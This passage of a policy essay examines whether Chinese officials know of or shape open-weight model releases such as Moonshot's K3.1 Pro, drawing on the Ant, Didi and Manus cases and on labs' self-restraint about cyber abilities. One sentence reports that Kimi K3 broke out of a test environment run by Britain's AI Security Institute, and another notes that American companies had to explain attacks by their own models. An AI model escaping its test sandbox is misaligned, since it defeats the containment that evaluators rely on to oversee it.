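His account of what might change officials' minds has also held up fairly well. He doubted that they feared dissidents with open models, since they have good reason to feel in control of the Chinese internet, and he thought cyber threats to Chinese interests were more likely to sway them. In October the MOFCOM spokesperson cited the danger that non-state actors or malicious entities would use the technology against critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. That concern led to a proposed ban on exporting certain hacking tools, but not to a general limit on open weights. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke similarly reads the draft as Beijing continuing to allow open models while making clear that it can stop them.

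Better evidence could separate the three explanations.

- **Dated paperwork.** A registration form that named a model and predated its upload would rule out ignorance. MiniMax's notice comes close. A test report by a state laboratory with an early date would go much further, because it would show that somebody had looked.
- **A broken promise.** The telling case would be a lab that announced a date, missed it, and later published an altered model or nothing. Investigators would have to rule out a shortage of chips, which has delayed Chinese models before.
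- **Officials' behaviour afterwards.** After R1 the authorities reportedly restricted the travel of some DeepSeek staff and screened its would-be investors, which looks like surprise. No comparable scramble followed K3 or K3.1 Pro, so officials were probably less surprised by them.
- **The same change at several labs.** If an official had set a limit, labs would probably test for the same ability and stop at the same level. Webster's second warning sign, government-required limits inside open models, would look like this.

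For K3.1 Pro, Beijing's ignorance is the least likely of the three explanations, because the news had been public for twelve days during a national argument about exporting this kind of model. The other two are approval and indifference, and the record doesn't favour one over the other.

### Ant, Didi and Manus

Beijing has intervened against technology companies on other matters. Three cases with well-known dates show how early it tends to act when it cares.

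| Case | What the state knew beforehand | When it acted | Could it undo the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group's share sale, 2020 | Nearly everything; regulators had approved it | Two days before trading | Yes, investors got their money back |
| Didi's New York listing, 2021 | The plan; officials reportedly had doubts | Two days after trading began | Partly, and it took a year |
| Meta's purchase of Manus, 2025–26 | Apparently nothing before the announcement | About four months after the signing | Mostly, by reversing the sale |

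Ant published its prospectus in August 2020. The Shanghai exchange approved the listing in September, and the securities regulator cleared it in October. Officials therefore had all the information they could want when they approved it. Then, on 24 October, Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech. The summons and the suspension followed within ten days, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi himself had made the decision. The following April, the authorities fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, which Nye and Sun describe as a record.

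Beijing stopped Ant's share offering at the last minute because someone at the top became angry. Officials had known the relevant facts for weeks without objecting. The stop worked only because Ant had not yet delivered its shares, so even this case, the best example of a last-minute stop, doesn't show that Beijing can always intervene that late.

The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021. The Wall Street Journal soon reported that the CAC had suggested weeks earlier that Didi postpone the listing and check its data security. On 2 July the CAC announced a security review, and two days later it ordered app stores to remove the app. Nye and Sun describe Didi's decision to list as unilateral and note the fine of 8 billion yuan (about 1.2 billion dollars) that followed in July 2022, after Didi had left the New York exchange. The CAC accused the company of pretending to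 comply while doing the opposite.

This is the closest recorded case to an official knowing in advance, understanding the issue and speaking up in time, but the company ignored the advice. Founders have certainly learned from it, so a lab that received such a suggestion in 2026 would be much more likely to listen. The case still counts against relying on informal advice as a safeguard, because the state resorted to punishing the company afterwards.

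Manus had moved to Singapore before Meta signed the purchase in December 2025. According to ChinaTalk, MOFCOM reviewed the deal, then the NDRC led a security review, and the parties had to reverse it. Beijing could act four months late because one identifiable buyer held the company, but it couldn't undo whatever Meta's engineers had learned in the meantime. ChinaTalk also observes that the registration duty, which covers such changes of control, effectively turns the Manus case into a rule, so officials evidently thought they had found out about the deal too late.

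In two of the three cases, the state acted after the event and accepted an imperfect remedy. That approach works tolerably well for company ownership and share listings. But if the CAC had stepped in two days after K3's weights were released, as it did with Didi, there would already have been copies on machines in other countries, and no fine would have removed them.

### Companies that adjust before anyone asks

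A serious objection to this analysis is that missed release dates are the wrong place to look for the state's influence. In China an official who dislikes a plan can mention it over dinner, and a founder who remembers what happened to Ant and Didi will drop the plan. Outsiders would see no missed date, because the company would never have announced one. The founder may even drop the plan without being told. Nye and Sun call adjusting in advance "proactive alignment" and conclude that public crackdowns have become less necessary because companies now control themselves.

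Labs have material reasons to behave this way. The state approves chip imports and also subsidizes computing power. Nye and Sun report that in March 2025 Shenzhen distributed nearly 200 million yuan in vouchers for training models to more than 40 AI and robotics companies. Shanghai followed with 6 billion yuan in computing vouchers. A lab that annoyed officials could lose this kind of support without anyone mentioning its models.

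Recent releases support the argument. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have all reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models since MOFCOM proposed its export ban. Z.ai carried out security reviews before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. It had taken part in MOFCOM's meetings about unreleased models weeks earlier. In early November, the NDRC also said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

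Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, and launched the model one week after the October draft appeared. That is very little time to train, test and release a model of that size, so the changes can't simply be a response to the published draft. According to UDN, two lawyers at the Beijing firm Dacheng compared that draft with a first version from several months earlier and found that officials had taken up several of the companies' concerns. Leading companies had evidently seen earlier drafts, so Moonshot may have read the entry on hacking tools in the summer.

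If so, the consultation did change a model before its release. But the change came from what the ministry told the labs, and didn't require the ministry to know anything about K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot also had its own reasons to cut back. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, and American companies had spent the summer explaining attacks by their own models. Moonshot removed training data, while Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model and Alibaba tightened security and withheld the weights. A common instruction would probably have produced more uniform changes, so this looks more like several companies reacting to the same worries.

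Proactive alignment is also too flexible an explanation. Nye and Sun count DeepSeek's permissive MIT licence as an example, but they write that it went well beyond anything a policy document required. The government didn't endorse open-source AI communities in its work report until March 2026, more than a year after R1, so one could as easily say that the government aligned itself with DeepSeek. And if Moonshot aligned itself by publishing a model of 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba by withholding one of 2.4 trillion, we can't use the theory to predict what a lab will do with its next model.

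Even where the argument applies, it doesn't mean that anyone reviews the model. An informal word can stop a release only if the person who knows a model is coming also understands what it can do and speaks before the upload. In the channels on record, the people with advance notice are mostly not the people with the expertise. The party secretary who knows the date can't judge the model, and as far as outsiders know, the state laboratories that could judge it don't get the weights early. MOFCOM was notified of MiniMax's unreleased models on a form that has no questions about dangerous capabilities.

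Self-restraint avoids this problem by leaving the judgment to the lab instead of officials. According to Metro Libre, the published K3.1 Pro solves 81 percent of the problems in a hard cyber benchmark by Moonshot's own figures, while a version without the restrictions solves 90.5 percent. Moonshot chose the benchmark, ran it and decided without needing any official's agreement that 81 percent was low enough, which may be a sensible compromise.

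Moonshot left some data out of the model's training, but the effect may not last once the weights are released, because anyone with the hardware can train the model further on that data. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing such material was a good balance of cost and effectiveness, but that no current method could eliminate the risk.

Having to guess what officials want has also made small exporters with ordinary products cautious, while the labs with the strongest models keep publishing. The founder of a start-up that sells AI to businesses abroad told the STAR Market Daily that before the October draft, companies had to judge the limits for themselves, and that many had held back abroad to avoid trouble (财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026)).

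A lab that tries to anticipate officials will also look mainly for the dangers they have already named. In November, Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become capable of real harm. The cuts that Ding and Anderson describe all involve cyber abilities.
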